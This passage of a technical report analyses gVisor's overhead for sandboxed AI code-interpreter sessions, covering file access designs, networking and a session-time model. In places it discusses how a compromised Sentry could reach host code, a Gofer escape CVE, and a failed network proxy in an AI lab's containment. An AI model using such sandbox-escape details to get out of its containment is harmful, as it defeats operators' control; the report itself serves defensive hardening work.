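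Ranjan reports that in Google's tests, LISAFS cut the Gofer's memory use by 30 to 60 percent and gVisor's overhead on a large software build by about 15 percent. App Engine programs started over 25 percent faster on average during the rollout. The gVisor team estimates that the new file-system code had already halved the overhead of file access.

### Directfs: opening files without the Gofer

Since June 2023, the Sentry has opened files itself by default. When the sandbox starts, the Gofer passes the Sentry a descriptor for each mount point, the top folder of each set of files the container may use. The Sentry then makes host calls such as `openat` relative to these descriptors. Opening the pandas file takes only a few host calls and no switches to the Gofer, and reading it works as before.

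This lets an attacker who has compromised the Sentry make the host kernel open, create and delete files in the container, and choose many of the arguments. The attacker can therefore reach the host's file-system code directly, where a bug could let them complete an escape. No more of the user's data is exposed, because the Gofer would have provided the same files on request. The Sentry also needs the Gofer's privileges for this work, including two capabilities that override file permissions.

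Several restrictions limit the damage. The filter accepts `openat` only with the flag `O_NOFOLLOW`, which makes the call fail if the last name in the path is a symbolic link. The Sentry can't access the host's `/proc` and gets no descriptor for any folder outside the container's files. According to Ranjan, it can't use `..` to reach such folders either. Ranjan also describes a separate user namespace for the Sentry, but the default installation that Andronchik and Lokhmakov inspected lacked one. Ranjan acknowledges that with directfs, gVisor relies less on its own filter and more on Linux's isolation of file systems.

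Ranjan concludes that directfs doesn't compromise security, but gVisor's current manual page, *Filesystem*, presents it as a trade-off. Setting `--directfs=false` gives the Sentry a stricter filter and fewer capabilities but makes file access slower. This setting doesn't remove the Gofer, which was the escape route in CVE-2026-96812.

### The overlay: changes that stay inside

Most of what a session writes is temporary. *Rootfs Overlay* (Ranjan, 2023) describes a way to keep these changes inside the sandbox, and this method became the default in May 2023. The container's root file system now has the image as a lower layer, which the sandbox can only read, and a tmpfs, a file system that the Sentry keeps in memory, as an upper layer. The tmpfs holds every file that the session creates or changes.

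The Sentry can find, open, rename or delete a file in the upper layer without using the Gofer or making a host call. This doesn't apply to the pandas package at first, because its files are in the image. If a script changes a pandas file, the Sentry copies that file into the upper layer and uses the copy from then on.

Keeping the contents of all these files in memory could exceed the session's limit, so by default the Sentry stores them together in one private file on the host, which it maps into its own memory. Writing a chart to disk then means copying data in memory, and the host kernel saves it to the file later. The file is in the container's folder on the host, so Kubernetes can still count it towards a storage limit, but programs in the sandbox can't see it.

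The overlay helps security by reducing the number of requests that leave the sandbox and keeping the shared image unchanged. But it also relies more on the Sentry's own file-system code, which contained the flaw CVE-2026-95702.

The table compares the designs for a file that the Sentry hasn't looked up before. It counts only switches between the Sentry and the Gofer.

| Design | Default by | Gofer round trips per open | Process switches | Each later read |
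|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9P with the old file-system code | 2018 | At least 8 | At least 16 | One host call |
| LISAFS | August 2022 | 2 | 4 | One host call |
| Directfs | June 2023 | 0 | 0 | One host call |
| Overlay, for files the session has written | May 2023 | 0 | 0 | No host call |

Because of the overlay, the finished chart doesn't appear as a separate file on the host. A provider that wants to collect it usually uses a bind mount, which makes a host folder visible in the container. By default, the overlay covers only the root file system, so files written to a bind mount reach the host.

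### Exclusive and shared access

The Sentry can reuse what it knows about a file only if nobody else changes the file. gVisor has two modes for this.

In exclusive mode, the default for the root file system, the Sentry assumes that nothing else changes the files, so it can answer repeated lookups from memory. This helps when Python searches the same folders again and again. But if the provider copies a file from the host into the running container's root file system, the file may not appear in the session.

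Bind mounts use shared mode, in which the Sentry checks with the host on each access that its information is still current. This requires extra requests, but it means that a spreadsheet the provider adds to the mount during the session shows up in the sandbox.

A provider can switch bind mounts to exclusive mode with `--file-access-mounts=exclusive`. gVisor recommends this for datasets that don't change and for folders that belong to one container. If another process changes the files, the session may use outdated information or corrupt its data. The option applies to all of the sandbox's bind mounts, so it is unsuitable if the provider delivers new uploads into any of them.

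### What researchers measured in 2019 and 2021

The best-known figures on gVisor's file access come from *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a HotCloud workshop paper. The study used a server with two eight-core 2.4 GHz Intel processors, 128 GB of memory and Ubuntu 16.04. To separate the sources of overhead, the researchers added three versions of a trivial system call to gVisor. One stayed in the Sentry, one made a host call, and one went through the Gofer. In an ordinary container, the call took 0.29 microseconds.

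| How gVisor handled the call | KVM | ptrace |
|---|---|---|
| In the Sentry alone | 0.63 µs | 9.23 µs |
| With a host call | 5.96 µs | 9.71 µs |
| With a request to the Gofer | 45.5 µs | 51.1 µs |

A Gofer request added more than 40 microseconds under both KVM and ptrace. A host call added about 5 microseconds under KVM, where the Sentry has to leave guest mode first, but only 0.5 microseconds under ptrace, where the Sentry already runs as an ordinary host process. The Sentry also runs that way under Systrap, the newer platform that is now the default, so a host call there probably adds closer to 0.5 microseconds than 5.

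Opening and closing a file took 518 microseconds through the Gofer, 216 times as long as the 2.4 microseconds it took in an ordinary container. The file was in the host's memory, so disk speed doesn't explain the difference. The Gofer time is about as long as eleven of the bare Gofer requests in the table, which is consistent with 9P's many round trips. With a tmpfs inside the Sentry, the same test took 28.4 microseconds.

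Small reads from host files were up to 11 times slower in gVisor than in an ordinary container, but gVisor was competitive at about 1 MB per read. Reads from the Sentry's internal tmpfs were competitive at 64 KB. Young and colleagues also timed imports of nine Python packages, including NumPy and Matplotlib. Imports usually took two to four times as long as in an ordinary container when the packages were on the host, and 40 to 70 percent less time when they were already in the Sentry's tmpfs. The overlay later applied much the same idea to files that a session writes.

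*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021) compared gVisor with containers and virtual machines on a server with a fast solid-state drive. The test used fio, a standard disk benchmark, to read and write a large file in 128 KB blocks. gVisor and Kata Containers, which puts each container in a virtual machine, were at most half as fast as the other systems.

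Van Rijn and Rellermeyer blamed the low speed on 9P and the Gofer. That is convincing for opening files but less so for this test, which spends nearly all its time reading and writing a file that is already open. According to Young and colleagues, the Sentry does that work through its own host calls. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer say the Sentry can't make such calls. They didn't test the Gofer separately, so the low speed may have had another cause.

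### When gVisor appears faster than Linux

Van Rijn and Rellermeyer left gVisor out of their test of small random reads because its data kept coming from memory, even after they cleared the caches on both sides. In August 2026, Junior, the user who couldn't reproduce gVisor's published figures, found gVisor five to six times faster than runc at random 4 KB reads and writes. The same caching problem probably explains this odd result. Turning off directfs and the overlay made little difference.

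Junior had set fio to bypass the cache, but the file was only 512 MB and would easily fit in the host's memory. If gVisor didn't pass that setting on to the host, the test compared reads from memory under gVisor with reads from disk under runc. Koopmans, the gVisor developer who replied, said something was wrong with the result. A benchmark of gVisor's file access is hard to interpret unless it shows whether the data came from memory or disk.

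### gVisor's own figures and newer tests

gVisor's developers tested directfs on Systrap with files in bind mounts. The call `stat`, which looks up a file's details, became more than twice as fast. A set of realistic workloads took 12 percent less time, and loading a Ruby program took 17 percent less.

On a desktop computer with the KVM platform, a stress test that creates and changes a large tree of files took 262.79 seconds without the overlay and 3.18 seconds with it. Ranjan warns against expecting the same speedup from real programs. The overlay halved the time that gVisor added to a build of the Abseil library.

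Independent tests since then are few and mostly rough:

- *Caging the Agents* (2026), about AI agents in healthcare, reports that sequential reads had an overhead of roughly 20 to 40 percent in gVisor.
- An undated personal blog post, *a tour of the gvisor front*, compares gVisor on Systrap with runc. Computing a checksum of a 256 MB file in about 8,000 reads took 1.41 times as long.
- Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, timed imports of pandas, PyTorch and the language package NLTK in sandboxes from a large shared image. Each took between 1.00 and 2.80 seconds. They ran no comparison with runc, so these are total times, not gVisor's overhead.

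File access can also delay the end of a session. Han (2025), in *Performance question on Gofer cleanup*, reported that the Gofer sometimes paused for about two seconds while a container shut down. This happened with 1,000 files in 10 folders, but not with the same number of files spread over 1,000 folders. The user would already have the chart by then, but the machine would take slightly longer to become free for the next session.

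### Importing pandas

In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, starting Python and importing pandas and NumPy took about 9,000 system calls in an ordinary container. We assume that 2,000 of these calls open a file and 4,000 look one up, that each path contains seven names, and that the Sentry has nothing cached.

With 9P, each open needs eight Gofer requests and each lookup needs seven, for a total of 44,000. With LISAFS, each open needs two and each lookup needs one, for a total of 8,000. For directfs, we assume three host calls per open and one per lookup. The table shows these counts multiplied by the times from 2019, which are 45 microseconds per Gofer request and 0.5 to 5.3 microseconds per host call.

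| Design | Requests | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| 9P | 44,000 to the Gofer | 2.0 s |
| LISAFS | 8,000 to the Gofer | 0.36 s |
| Directfs | 10,000 to the host kernel | 0.005 to 0.05 s |

These are worst cases, since the Sentry would cache folders such as `site-packages` after the first lookup. But they exclude the work that the Sentry's own file-system code does for each file and the few milliseconds that interception adds.

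With directfs, accessing the files probably takes at most about 5 percent of the time of even the fastest import that Sivaraman and colleagues measured. Python spends most of the rest loading and running the packages' code.

Import time depends much more on whether Python has to compile that code first. Python normally saves compiled code, called bytecode, so that it can skip this step next time. When the image contained no bytecode, the three imports took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds, and compilation made up 56 to 70 percent of that. In a gVisor session, newly compiled bytecode goes into the overlay and disappears when the session ends, so the next session has to compile everything again. A provider should therefore compile the packages when it builds the image.

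Slow storage beneath the sandbox can also slow a program more than gVisor does. *Memory Snapshots* (Belotti, 2025) reports that importing PyTorch on Modal takes 26,000 system calls, and that a program that does only this takes about 5 seconds to start. At the KVM speed Tan and He measured, intercepting those calls accounts for only about 0.02 seconds of this. Modal's file system fetches files only when a program requests them, which delays each read.

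### Reading one large file

Now suppose the sales data is a single 1 GB CSV file. Python opens it once, so the time to open it hardly matters. Assuming pandas reads it in 256 KB pieces, it needs about 3,800 reads. In the 2019 test, a call plus a host call took 6 to 10 microseconds, so the reads would take between 23 and 37 milliseconds. Assuming pandas then needs 10 seconds to turn the text into a table, the user won't notice the time spent on reads.

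The newer tests suggest a higher overhead, but still a small one. If the disk delivers 1 GB per second, an overhead of 20 to 40 percent would add 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, or at most 4 percent of the total. The checksum result is harder to apply because the post gives only a ratio. If the checksum took half a second under runc, gVisor added about 25 microseconds per read, which would add 0.1 seconds for the CSV file. Part of that difference could come from the container's slower start, if the timing included it.

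A Parquet file should do even better. Parquet stores each column separately and usually compressed, so pandas can skip columns it doesn't need and read the others in large pieces. Splitting a dataset into 10,000 small Parquet files would add overhead for each file, as with an import. Two Gofer requests per file would add 0.9 seconds in total with LISAFS, while three host calls per file would add at most 0.16 seconds with directfs.

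### SQLite and memory-mapped files

SQLite, a database that keeps all its data in one file, typically reads 4 KB at a time, so scanning a 1 GB database takes about 244,000 reads. At the same 6 to 10 microseconds each, those reads add up to 1.5 to 2.4 seconds, more than 60 times the figure for the CSV file. gVisor performed worst on small reads in 2019.

Writing can be slow too. By default, SQLite creates a small journal file for every transaction and deletes it afterwards. If a script saves 10,000 rows to a bind mount in separate transactions, LISAFS adds 1.8 seconds, assuming four Gofer requests per transaction. Directfs would cut this delay to 0.2 seconds or less, and putting all the rows in one transaction would almost eliminate it. A database in the root file system avoids these requests because the overlay holds the journal, but the database is lost when the session ends.

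Two sandboxes should not write to the same SQLite database through a bind mount unless the provider has checked that each respects the other's locks. They should not share the database at all when gVisor's file access is in exclusive mode.

A program can also map a file into its memory and use it like an array, as NumPy does with the option `mmap_mode="r"`. The first use of each part causes a page fault, but after that, according to gVisor's performance guide, access takes no longer than on plain Linux. Mapping therefore suits data that a script uses repeatedly better than scattered access to a huge file, which can cause a new fault almost every time.

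Python loads compiled libraries by mapping them into memory, and the packages that made the most mapping calls in the 2019 study were also the slowest to import from the host. But mapping saves memory, because sessions that use the same image can share a single copy of NumPy's libraries in the host's page cache. The timing leaks described in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* depend on this sharing.

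### Settings that help

Directfs and the overlay are on by default, so a provider with a recent release already has the two largest improvements. Scripts should put temporary files in the root file system and use bind mounts only for uploads and results. A few other settings can help further:

| Setting | What it does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| `--file-access-mounts=exclusive` | Avoids repeated checks on bind mounts | Unsafe if anything else changes the files |
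| `--dcache=5000` | Remembers more files that are not in use, instead of 1,000 per mount | Uses more memory |
| `--overlay2=all:memory` | Keeps all changes in memory, including those to bind mounts | Uses up the session's memory, and results never reach the host |
| An EROFS image | Lets the Sentry read packages without any host calls | The provider has to convert its images |

EROFS is a read-only file-system format that stores a whole image in one file. The Sentry maps this file into its memory and finds the pandas package there without going through the Gofer. If the sandbox has no bind mounts, it can run without a Gofer. A provider that does use bind mounts could turn directfs off and lose little speed, since only uploads and results would still go through the Gofer. Turning directfs off would again prevent a compromised Sentry from making file-opening calls.

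Another way to avoid import delays is to save a sandbox after Python has loaded its packages and start each session from that snapshot. In November 2026, gVisor's developers reported restoring a 2 GiB sandbox in 939 milliseconds from disk, or 71 milliseconds if the snapshot was already in the page cache. Sivaraman and colleagues prepared 33 snapshots, totaling 10 GB, with different combinations of packages. Across 1,535 test scripts, starting a sandbox and finishing its imports took an average of 0.8 seconds with these snapshots, compared with 4.9 seconds with one large image.

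Sessions restored from the same snapshot begin with identical memory, which Belotti warns can undermine a program's assumptions about randomness. If Python had set up its random-number generator before the snapshot was taken, two users could get the same "random" sample from their data, so the provider should reseed the generator after each restore.

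## What does network access cost?

gVisor's network overhead would be barely noticeable in most sessions. Netstack, the network stack inside the Sentry, is slower than Linux's own, but the internet connection or the remote server is usually slower still. The slowdown matters more on very fast links, over long distances, and in programs that exchange thousands of tiny messages with a nearby server.

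### A download, step by step

Suppose the script downloads the sales data from a website. Python creates a socket, connects to the server and calls `recv` repeatedly to collect the data. In gVisor, that socket exists only in Netstack, not on the host.

The sandbox has its own network namespace with a virtual Ethernet device, which works like a cable to the host. At startup, runsc copies the device's addresses and routes into Netstack because, as a comment in Debian's *network.go* explains, the program expects to see the same network inside the sandbox. The Sentry also receives one raw socket for the device, and all traffic except loopback passes through it. Based on gVisor's *Networking Guide*, the data then arrives as follows:

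1. The host's network card receives a packet, and the host kernel routes it to the virtual device.
2. A goroutine in the Sentry reads the packet from the raw socket.
3. Netstack examines the headers and puts the packet in a queue.
4. Another goroutine does the TCP work, which includes putting the data in order and acknowledging it to the server.
5. The Sentry copies the data into Python's memory, and `recv` returns.

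Uploads take the reverse route. Netstack builds and queues the packets, and a separate goroutine writes them to the raw socket in batches. If the site uses HTTPS, Python's encryption library decrypts the data inside the sandbox at normal speed.

### Where the time goes

Linux normally copies incoming data once, from the kernel to the program. With gVisor, the host kernel copies it to the Sentry, which copies it again for Python. The goroutines also have to wait for one another, and if the Sentry is idle, the host kernel must first wake one of its threads.

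Every TCP packet carries a checksum of its contents, and checking it in software means reading every byte again. Network cards usually do this check, and Netstack skips its own if the device reports that the packet has already passed.

The number of packets matters more, because each one takes some work regardless of its size. A packet usually holds at most 1,500 bytes, so a 1 GB file needs about 690,000 of them. Generic segmentation offload (GSO) reduces this to about 15,000 large packets by letting a network stack hand over up to 64 KB at a time, which the host or the network card splits just before transmission. runsc uses GSO by default. According to gVisor's *Networking*, turning it off greatly reduces performance, especially for large transfers.

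Receive offload (GRO) merges incoming packets. Whited's *go.mod,net/tstun,wgengine/netstack* (2024) added it to Tailscale, a private-network program that uses Netstack as a library. Throughput between two computers with Intel i5-12400 processors rose from 4.10 to 9.14 Gbit/s. runsc might not gain as much, because the host kernel may have already merged the packets before Netstack reads them.

Go's memory management also slows networking. Netstack used to allocate new buffers for its packets and leave them to Go's garbage collector, which finds and frees unused memory. In *How we Eliminated 99% of gVisor Networking Memory Allocations*, Manning (2022) reports that allocation and garbage collection took 20 to 30 percent of Netstack's processing time in throughput tests. Since October 2022, Netstack has reused buffers from a pool, which raised throughput by more than 30 percent.

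The drawback is that Netstack's developers now have to count the users of each buffer themselves. Mistakes in this kind of counting caused two of gVisor's CVEs, both in other parts of the Sentry. Manning says that every new Netstack test must check for unreleased buffers to catch such mistakes.

### Old throughput figures, newer request tests

Most measurements of gVisor's raw throughput are several years old. The more recent tests timed requests to the nginx web server. They include one in *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about Edera's competing sandbox, and one in the blog post *a tour of the gvisor front*. Both used Systrap.

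| Source | Test | Hardware | With gVisor | Without gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues, 2019 | 1 GB download from a public site | Two 8-core Intel Xeon E5-2630 processors, 10 Gbit/s card | 34% of normal speed with KVM, 54% with ptrace | At most about 300 Mbit/s |
| gVisor, April 2020 | iperf3, a throughput test | Not given | 17 Gbit/s download, 8 Gbit/s upload | 42 and 43 Gbit/s |
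| van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021 | Response time, 90th percentile | Two AMD EPYC 7542 processors | 3 to 4 times that of other sandboxes | Not given |
| *Goldilocks Isolation*, January 2025 | 10,000 nginx requests | 8-core Intel Xeon, 3.2 GHz | 220 ms | 15 ms in Docker |
| *a tour of the gvisor front*, undated | 10 seconds of nginx requests | Not given | 5.79 times slower | Not given |

In 2019, large downloads in gVisor were slow, but 1 MB downloads ran at about normal speed. Netstack's processing speed probably wasn't the cause, because even the fastest download used only a few percent of the network card's capacity. The ptrace platform also did better than KVM on downloads, even though its system calls were much slower.

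A more likely cause is the way Netstack handled TCP over long distances. According to gVisor's 2020 post, Netstack lacked several TCP extensions that help on poor or distant connections. The post also reported that upload speed had improved about 10,000-fold since May 2019, which implies that uploads had previously run at less than 1 Mbit/s.

Van Rijn and Rellermeyer also ran iperf3. Plain Linux reached 37.28 Gbit/s and Docker about 10 percent less, while gVisor was far behind. They too blamed missing TCP features, but slow packet processing is a more likely cause here because the client ran on the same machine as the sandbox, with no long or unreliable connection between them.

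The nginx time in *Goldilocks Isolation* can't be the total for 10,000 requests, since 15 ms would allow only 1.5 microseconds for each. The ratio of gVisor's time to Docker's may still be meaningful, and it suggests gVisor was about 15 times slower. Both nginx tests are hard on gVisor because a web server does little between system calls.

Netstack causes only part of that delay. In the blog post's test with the database Redis, tiny requests took 12.4 times as long under gVisor as under runc when gVisor used Netstack, and 10.6 times as long when it used the host's network stack. Most of the extra time therefore came from the Sentry's handling of system calls, which happens with either stack.

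gVisor's performance guide argues that most of the network overhead comes from Netstack's immaturity and not from the sandbox's design, so further work could reduce it. The improvements since 2020 support this, though without a current iperf3 result it is hard to know how much of the gap remains.

### A slow upload with another cause

*1-5 Mbit/s upload throughput in container*, a 2024 bug report on GitHub, reports that uploads from gVisor ran at 1 to 5 Mbit/s on Google Cloud machines with Nvidia H100 processors, compared with more than 2,000 Mbit/s on the host. Machines with the older A100 did not have this problem.

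gVisor's developers first found two real faults in Netstack. It sometimes slowed down unnecessarily after resending a large packet, and it had a feature for finding the largest packet size a route can carry, which nobody had turned on. They fixed both, but the uploads were still slow.

One developer then reproduced the problem in Kata Containers, where a real Linux kernel handles the network traffic. The fault was in a Google network driver that dropped large GSO packets unless their type field had exactly the expected value. A setting in runsc avoided the problem in the meantime.

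### What host networking gives up

With `--network=host`, the Sentry uses the host kernel's network stack instead of Netstack. Even loopback traffic, such as messages between the parts of a Jupyter notebook, then goes through the host's stack.

With host networking, the Sentry needs 15 more host system calls, and the program's connections use the host's TCP code and socket options. In 2020, the gVisor project put Linux's networking code at about 1.1 million lines, several times the size of all of gVisor. If Linux has a bug that an attacker can trigger through one of the newly exposed calls, code in the sandbox could exploit it, according to a reply in the project's mailing-list thread *Gvisor and network=host*. The protection of files and other system calls stays the same.

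This mode may help a service that moves data at tens of gigabits per second. It is a poor choice for a code interpreter, which seldom needs that speed and runs unchecked code. It also supports fewer network features than Netstack, because some features would require host calls that gVisor's developers consider unsafe.

To control where traffic goes, a provider can keep Netstack and use an experimental option that sends packets to a separate proxy program instead of the virtual device. The proxy could, for example, allow connections only to a package site. gVisor leaves all the filtering to the proxy, and any additional network interfaces bypass it. The proxy therefore needs careful review, particularly since the part of Anthropic's containment that failed was also a network proxy.

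### Installing a package

When the assistant runs `pip install`, Python contacts a package site, downloads one or more compressed files and unpacks them. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) measured an average of 4.69 seconds for one such installation without a sandbox.

If the packages total 30 MB, receiving them at the iperf3 speeds from 2020 would take 14 milliseconds with Netstack and 6 with Linux. Over a 100 Mbit/s connection, the download takes 2.4 seconds with either, because both stacks spend nearly all that time waiting for data. The 8-millisecond difference is less than 0.2 percent of the 4.69 seconds. Writing the unpacked files probably matters more, though the overlay keeps the overhead of those writes low. A provider can avoid both the download and the writes by including common packages in the image.

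### Fetching a dataset

Netstack has more work to do for a larger file, but the network link still usually limits the transfer speed. *Fleet-Scale Pod Deployment with VPC-Native Networking in Managed Kubernetes* (2026) tested 200 pods, without gVisor, on one Amazon server, each receiving data from its own partner on another server. In all three network configurations, the pods together reached the server's burst limit of 12.5 Gbit/s, and adding pods only divided that capacity further.

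If 200 sessions share such a link equally, each gets 62.5 Mbit/s. The table shows how long downloading a 1 GB dataset from object storage would take at various speeds.

| Limit | Time for 1 GB |
|---|---|
| One of 200 equal shares of a 12.5 Gbit/s link | 128 s |
| A 1 Gbit/s connection | 8 s |
| A 10 Gbit/s connection | 0.8 s |
| Netstack at its 2020 download speed | 0.47 s |
| Linux in the same 2020 test | 0.19 s |

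Netstack limits transfer speed only when a single session has more than about 17 Gbit/s of bandwidth to itself and the storage service can deliver data that fast. The provider still pays for the extra processor time, even if the user notices no delay.

Downloads can be slower over long distances because a TCP receiver reports how much data it has room for, and the sender has to pause when that much is in transit. With room for 1 MB and a round trip of 80 milliseconds, a connection can carry at most 1 MB every 80 milliseconds, or 100 Mbit/s. The dataset would then take 80 seconds even on a 10 Gbit/s link. Whited noted in 2024 that Netstack's default receive buffer was still the bottleneck on fast, distant connections. Storing the data in the same region as the sandboxes largely avoids the problem, because at a round trip of 1 millisecond the same buffer allows 8 Gbit/s. Downloading several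 parts of the file at once also helps.

Providers can stop one session from taking too much of a shared link, but gVisor's built-in limit covers only outgoing traffic, so it doesn't slow downloads. A limit of 100 Mbit/s would make a 1 GB upload take about 80 seconds.

### Thousands of small requests

An API call sends a short request to another service and waits for the answer, so delay matters more than throughput. *Fast Userspace Networking for the Rest of Us* (2025) measured median round trips of 27 to 65 microseconds for tiny messages inside three large clouds. If gVisor made a 65-microsecond round trip four times as long, as in the worst case of the 2021 result, each call would take about 0.2 milliseconds longer. This estimate is rough because the cloud figures come from a network stack built for speed and the multiplier predates Systrap.

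| Calls, one after another | Time without gVisor | Added by gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to a web service that takes 100 ms | 100 s | 0.2 s |
| 1,000 to a nearby server that takes 65 µs | 0.07 s | 0.2 s |
| 100,000 to the same nearby server | 6.5 s | 20 s |

Calls to a language model take even longer than calls to many web services. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a different sandbox for AI agents, puts them at 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds and concludes that a small fixed network delay makes no practical difference. The third row shows the case to avoid, a script that looks up 100,000 customers one at a time in a nearby database. The script should request them in batches, which would also make it faster on plain Linux, and keep its connection open, because every new connection adds round trips before any data arrives.

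### No network at all

With `--network=none`, Netstack gives the sandbox only a loopback interface. Programs in the sandbox can still connect to each other, but they can't reach the internet, so `pip install` fails and packages have to be in the image. The Sentry also has no raw socket for an attacker to misuse.

A session without external networking avoids its overhead, but the provider still has to send in the model's code and get the results back. runsc can start Python in a running sandbox and connect to its standard input and output, and a bind mount can carry files such as an input spreadsheet and a finished chart. The overhead of these exchanges comes from ordinary system calls and file operations.

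Some providers may prefer to send code over the network to a small web server inside the sandbox. That requires an outside connection, so `none` won't work. The provider can keep Netstack and have the host's firewall block all traffic except to and from the provider's own controller. At Netstack's 2020 upload speed, a 100 KB chart would take about 0.1 milliseconds to send.

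## How much slower is a whole data-analysis session?

A typical data-analysis session probably takes a few percent to about 20% longer in gVisor than in an ordinary container. This is an estimate, because published tests of Python sessions in gVisor rarely include the same sessions under runc. It is the sum of the separate delays, checked against the available measurements.

### A model of session time

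The time a session takes in gVisor is roughly

*T* = *S* + *C* + *n*₁*c*₁ + *n*₂*c*₂ + …

*S* is the time gVisor needs to start the sandbox, and *C* is the time the code would take in an ordinary container that is already running. The other terms are the delays gVisor adds. Each *n* is the number of times the session needs the kernel for one kind of task, and each *c* is the extra time gVisor takes each time.

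The model assumes that computation runs at normal speed. Moebius, Pfandzelter and Bermbach (2024) tested this in *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?*, using a small Intel computer with the KVM platform. Calculating the billionth Fibonacci number and multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices each took about as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container or a virtual machine.

Two kinds of delay matter most in a data-analysis session:

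- **System calls.** The model adds 10 microseconds for each call, which is deliberately high. In the 2019 tests, a trivial call that needed the host took about that long under ptrace, and Systrap is faster.
- **New memory.** Moebius and colleagues had a program request 50 MiB and write to every page, the 4 KB unit in which Linux usually supplies memory. This took about 40 milliseconds in gVisor and less than half as long in an ordinary container. The difference is at least 1.6 microseconds for each of the 12,800 pages, so the model adds 2.

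The extra time per call also depends on the ordinary container used for comparison. In *ParaCell*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured 404 nanoseconds for `getpid` under runc on an AMD server with side-channel defences on. Tan and He's fastest Linux figure was 62 nanoseconds. A slower baseline makes gVisor's extra time look smaller, but the effect is small when each call adds 10 microseconds.

### One session, step by step

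Suppose a user uploads a 100 MB CSV file of sales. A script adds up the sales by month and region, joins the result to a table of targets, draws a chart and saves it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 9,000 system calls for starting Python and importing pandas and NumPy, so 15,000 is plausible when the script also imports Matplotlib, a charting package. The start-up times are rounded from Moebius and colleagues' results. The remaining call counts, memory amounts and ordinary times are assumptions.

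The last two columns show the same session with a 1 GB file. Loading, grouping and joining take ten times as long in an ordinary container as they do with the smaller file, and use ten times as much new memory.

| Step | System calls | New memory | Ordinary container | Added by gVisor | Ordinary container, 1 GB file | Added by gVisor, 1 GB file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the sandbox | – | – | 0.50 s | 0.20 s | 0.50 s | 0.20 s |
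| Import the packages | 15,000 | 100 MB | 1.50 s | 0.20 s | 1.50 s | 0.20 s |
| Load the file | 400 | 300 MB | 1.00 s | 0.15 s | 10.00 s | 1.54 s |
| Group and join | 1,000 | 200 MB | 0.50 s | 0.11 s | 5.00 s | 1.01 s |
| Draw the chart | 2,000 | 20 MB | 0.50 s | 0.03 s | 0.50 s | 0.03 s |
| Save the chart | 100 | – | 0.10 s | 0.00 s | 0.10 s | 0.00 s |
| Total | 18,500 | 620 MB | 4.10 s | 0.69 s | 17.60 s | 2.98 s |

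gVisor makes the session about 17 percent longer with both the 100 MB file and the 1 GB file, but for different reasons. With the 100 MB file, importing the packages is the longest step, and most of the time gVisor adds is in start-up and imports. With the 1 GB file, loading takes more than half of the session, and new memory accounts for about 2.6 of the 3 seconds gVisor adds.

The time per page is therefore the most important number in the model, but it is uncertain because it comes from the KVM platform. Under Systrap, each page fault needs a signal and a message to the Sentry, which could take longer, but the Sentry may be able to supply many pages at once. If new memory took no extra time, gVisor would add 9 percent to the length of the smaller session and only 2 percent to the larger one.

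### How the model compares with measurements

Sivaraman and colleagues came closest to testing whole sessions when they ran 1,535 data-science scripts in gVisor, each with eight processor cores and 8 GB of memory. With one large shared image, a script took 11.1 seconds on average. Start-up and imports made up 44 percent of that time, compared with half in the worked session with the smaller file. The model's proportions therefore look realistic, but without a runc baseline the test can't be used to confirm the size of gVisor's delay.

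When Moebius and colleagues loaded a 50 MiB file into memory, it took 87 milliseconds under runc and about 160 in gVisor. That difference is more than 70 milliseconds, but the model predicts only about 28, mostly for new memory. If the unexplained part grew in proportion to file size, gVisor would add about 22 percent to the larger session's time instead of 17.

The model fails completely for some programs with many threads, such as Yhinner's LightGBM job, because threads that wait for each other don't behave like plain computation. Even with one thread, that job took more than twice as long in gVisor. pandas does most of its work in a single thread, but a session that trains a machine-learning model could be much slower than the table suggests.

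Most results for AI agents also lack a baseline. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded the code an agent wrote for 1,084 tasks from three data-analysis benchmarks, then ran it again in sandboxes. The code took 4.4 hours in total, including 1.23 hours for start-up and imports. *Announcing Native Sandboxing in Ray* (Moritz, Kim and Zhang, 2026) reports that one trial of a coding agent took 29 seconds in gVisor on a machine with 14 processors. The median rose to 45 seconds when four trials ran at a time, but it might have risen under runc too.

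Users also have to wait for the language model, which makes gVisor's share of the delay smaller. Wu and colleagues assume from earlier research that coding agents spend about 40 percent of a task's time running tools. If gVisor makes that part 17 percent longer, the whole task takes about 7 percent longer. *Caging the Agents* compares the 2 to 5 milliseconds that gVisor added to opening a network connection with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to respond.

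### The workloads published with Systrap

When Bogomolov introduced Systrap, he tested it on `getpid` and on four programs that are more realistic. He published those results as a chart, but two other tests give a rough idea of how much similar programs slow down.

| Workload | How often it needs the kernel | Figure from another test |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling Abseil | Very often, mainly for files | About a third longer than without gVisor |
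| Converting video with ffmpeg | Seldom | None |
| Training models with TensorFlow on the processor | Sometimes, to fetch data | None |
| Storing values in Redis with five clients | Almost constantly, mainly for the network | 12.4 times as long for tiny requests |

The Abseil figure is calculated from Perot's test of the Sentry's filter. The filter's checks took 3.6 percent of the build time, which was about 15 percent of gVisor's overhead. The whole overhead was therefore about 24 percent of the build time, so the build took about 1.3 times as long as it would have without gVisor. The Redis figure comes from the blog post *a tour of the gvisor front*.

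A data-analysis session combines these patterns. Importing packages resembles the Abseil build because Python opens many small files. Adding up columns is closer to TensorFlow or ffmpeg. A session behaves like Redis only if the script sends thousands of tiny requests to a nearby server.

### Starting a sandbox

In Moebius and colleagues' test, a minimal Go program took about 656 milliseconds to start and answer a request in gVisor. It took roughly 500 milliseconds in a Linux microVM and slightly less in runc. Google Cloud gives a much lower figure for gVisor, under 200 milliseconds, but the researchers started their containers through Docker. According to gVisor's performance guide, Docker causes most of the start-up time in such tests.

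Starting many sandboxes at once takes longer. When the researchers started 100 copies of a program together, the average times were as follows:

| Program | runc | gVisor | Linux microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Go program | 6.5 s | 7.5 s | 4.3 s |
| Minimal Node.js program | 6.4 s | 16.7 s | 5.9 s |

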